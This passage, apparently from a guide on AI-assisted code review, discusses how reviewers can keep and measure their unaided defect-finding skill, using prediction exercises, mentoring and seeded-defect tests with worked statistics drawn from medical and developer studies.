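The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that unaided work is enough to maintain skill. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it, so they had plenty of practice, but their detection rate fell anyway. If the fall was real, a lack of feedback may explain it, since a doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't find out that day. A code reviewer can get feedback by running the agent after the unaided review and checking any findings it adds.

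Before running a test, a reviewer can write down how likely the finding is to be right, and why. For F2, they might write "80%, because a size of 0 reaches the division on line 14". When the test refutes the finding, the reviewer learns that they stopped tracing too early and missed the guard on line 5. After 40 or 50 findings, they can use the Brier score, described earlier for an agent's stated confidence, to measure how good their own predictions are.

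Bainbridge's point that knowledge grows through use and feedback supports this habit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that future studies could examine cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they accept a machine's answer, as a possible remedy. Predicting gives reviewers practice in tracing and judgement but not in searching for defects, because the finding already gives the location.

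**Explaining refutations to junior developers.** A senior developer who refutes F4, the SQL injection finding, can show a junior why the query is safe or, better still, ask the junior to explain it first. Refuted findings suit this exercise because the junior can't repeat the agent's explanation, as they could with a confirmed one. The exercise would also restore some of the mentoring that developers in the *Level Up!* survey feel reviews have lost.

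In the trial, the three people who asked for explanations along with code scored 68%, and the four who only had the assistant write code scored 39%. The groups are tiny, and the explanations came from a model. Shen and Tamkin list help from other people, including in code review, as future work.

### Measuring unaided detection

A team can test its reviewers with the agent off, using the same seeded-defect test it uses for a tool, including some copies with no seeded defect.

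The agent has to be actually turned off during the test, because people may use it even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, even after a warning. The researchers then changed platforms and used screen recordings to check. A team that doesn't want to record screens can hold the test in a meeting room, on a computer with no AI tools.

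Suppose a reviewer finds 11 of 20 seeded defects in one quarter and 8 of 20 in the next. The score has fallen from 55% to 40%, or 15 points. A rough 95% margin of error for the change is:

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 20 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 20) ≈ 0.31

The interval runs from a 46-point fall to a 16-point rise, so the reviewer may have lost much skill, lost none, or improved.

In medicine, too, individual scores vary by chance. The Hospitalist quotes a doctor who says his own detection rate may vary by 8% or more for this reason. In the Norwegian trial, one experienced doctor found growths in 36.1% of 216 examinations before using the software and in 28.5% of 260 afterwards. Even with that many examinations, the confidence interval for the change runs from a 16-point fall to a 1-point rise. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same, roughly as expected by chance if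 the software had no lasting effect.

Pooling the results of several reviewers narrows the interval. If nine people each go from 11 to 8 out of 20, the team's total falls from 99 to 72 out of 180, and the interval for the fall is 5 to 25 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point fall, a team needs about 170 defect reviews in each round, or eight to nine people with 20 each. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because results from the same person tend to be similar.

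Pooling doesn't help if the second set of defects happens to be harder, because every reviewer's score would fall. To prevent this, half the reviewers can start with set A and the other half with set B, then swap for the next round without discussing the defects in between.

Even a reliable fall in scores wouldn't show that the agent caused it. The team may have been busier that quarter, as the Polish endoscopists were. A stronger test would randomly assign reviewers either to write their own review first or to start from the agent's findings, and compare how the two groups' scores change. Detecting a 15-point difference between those changes would take roughly 34 reviewers, so smaller teams would have to pool their results with other teams.

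People also try harder when they know they are being tested. A good score shows that a reviewer can still find defects unaided, but they may search less carefully in everyday work, when the agent's list is already open. To measure this effect, the team can seed code with defects the agent is known to miss and have reviewers check it with the agent turned on.
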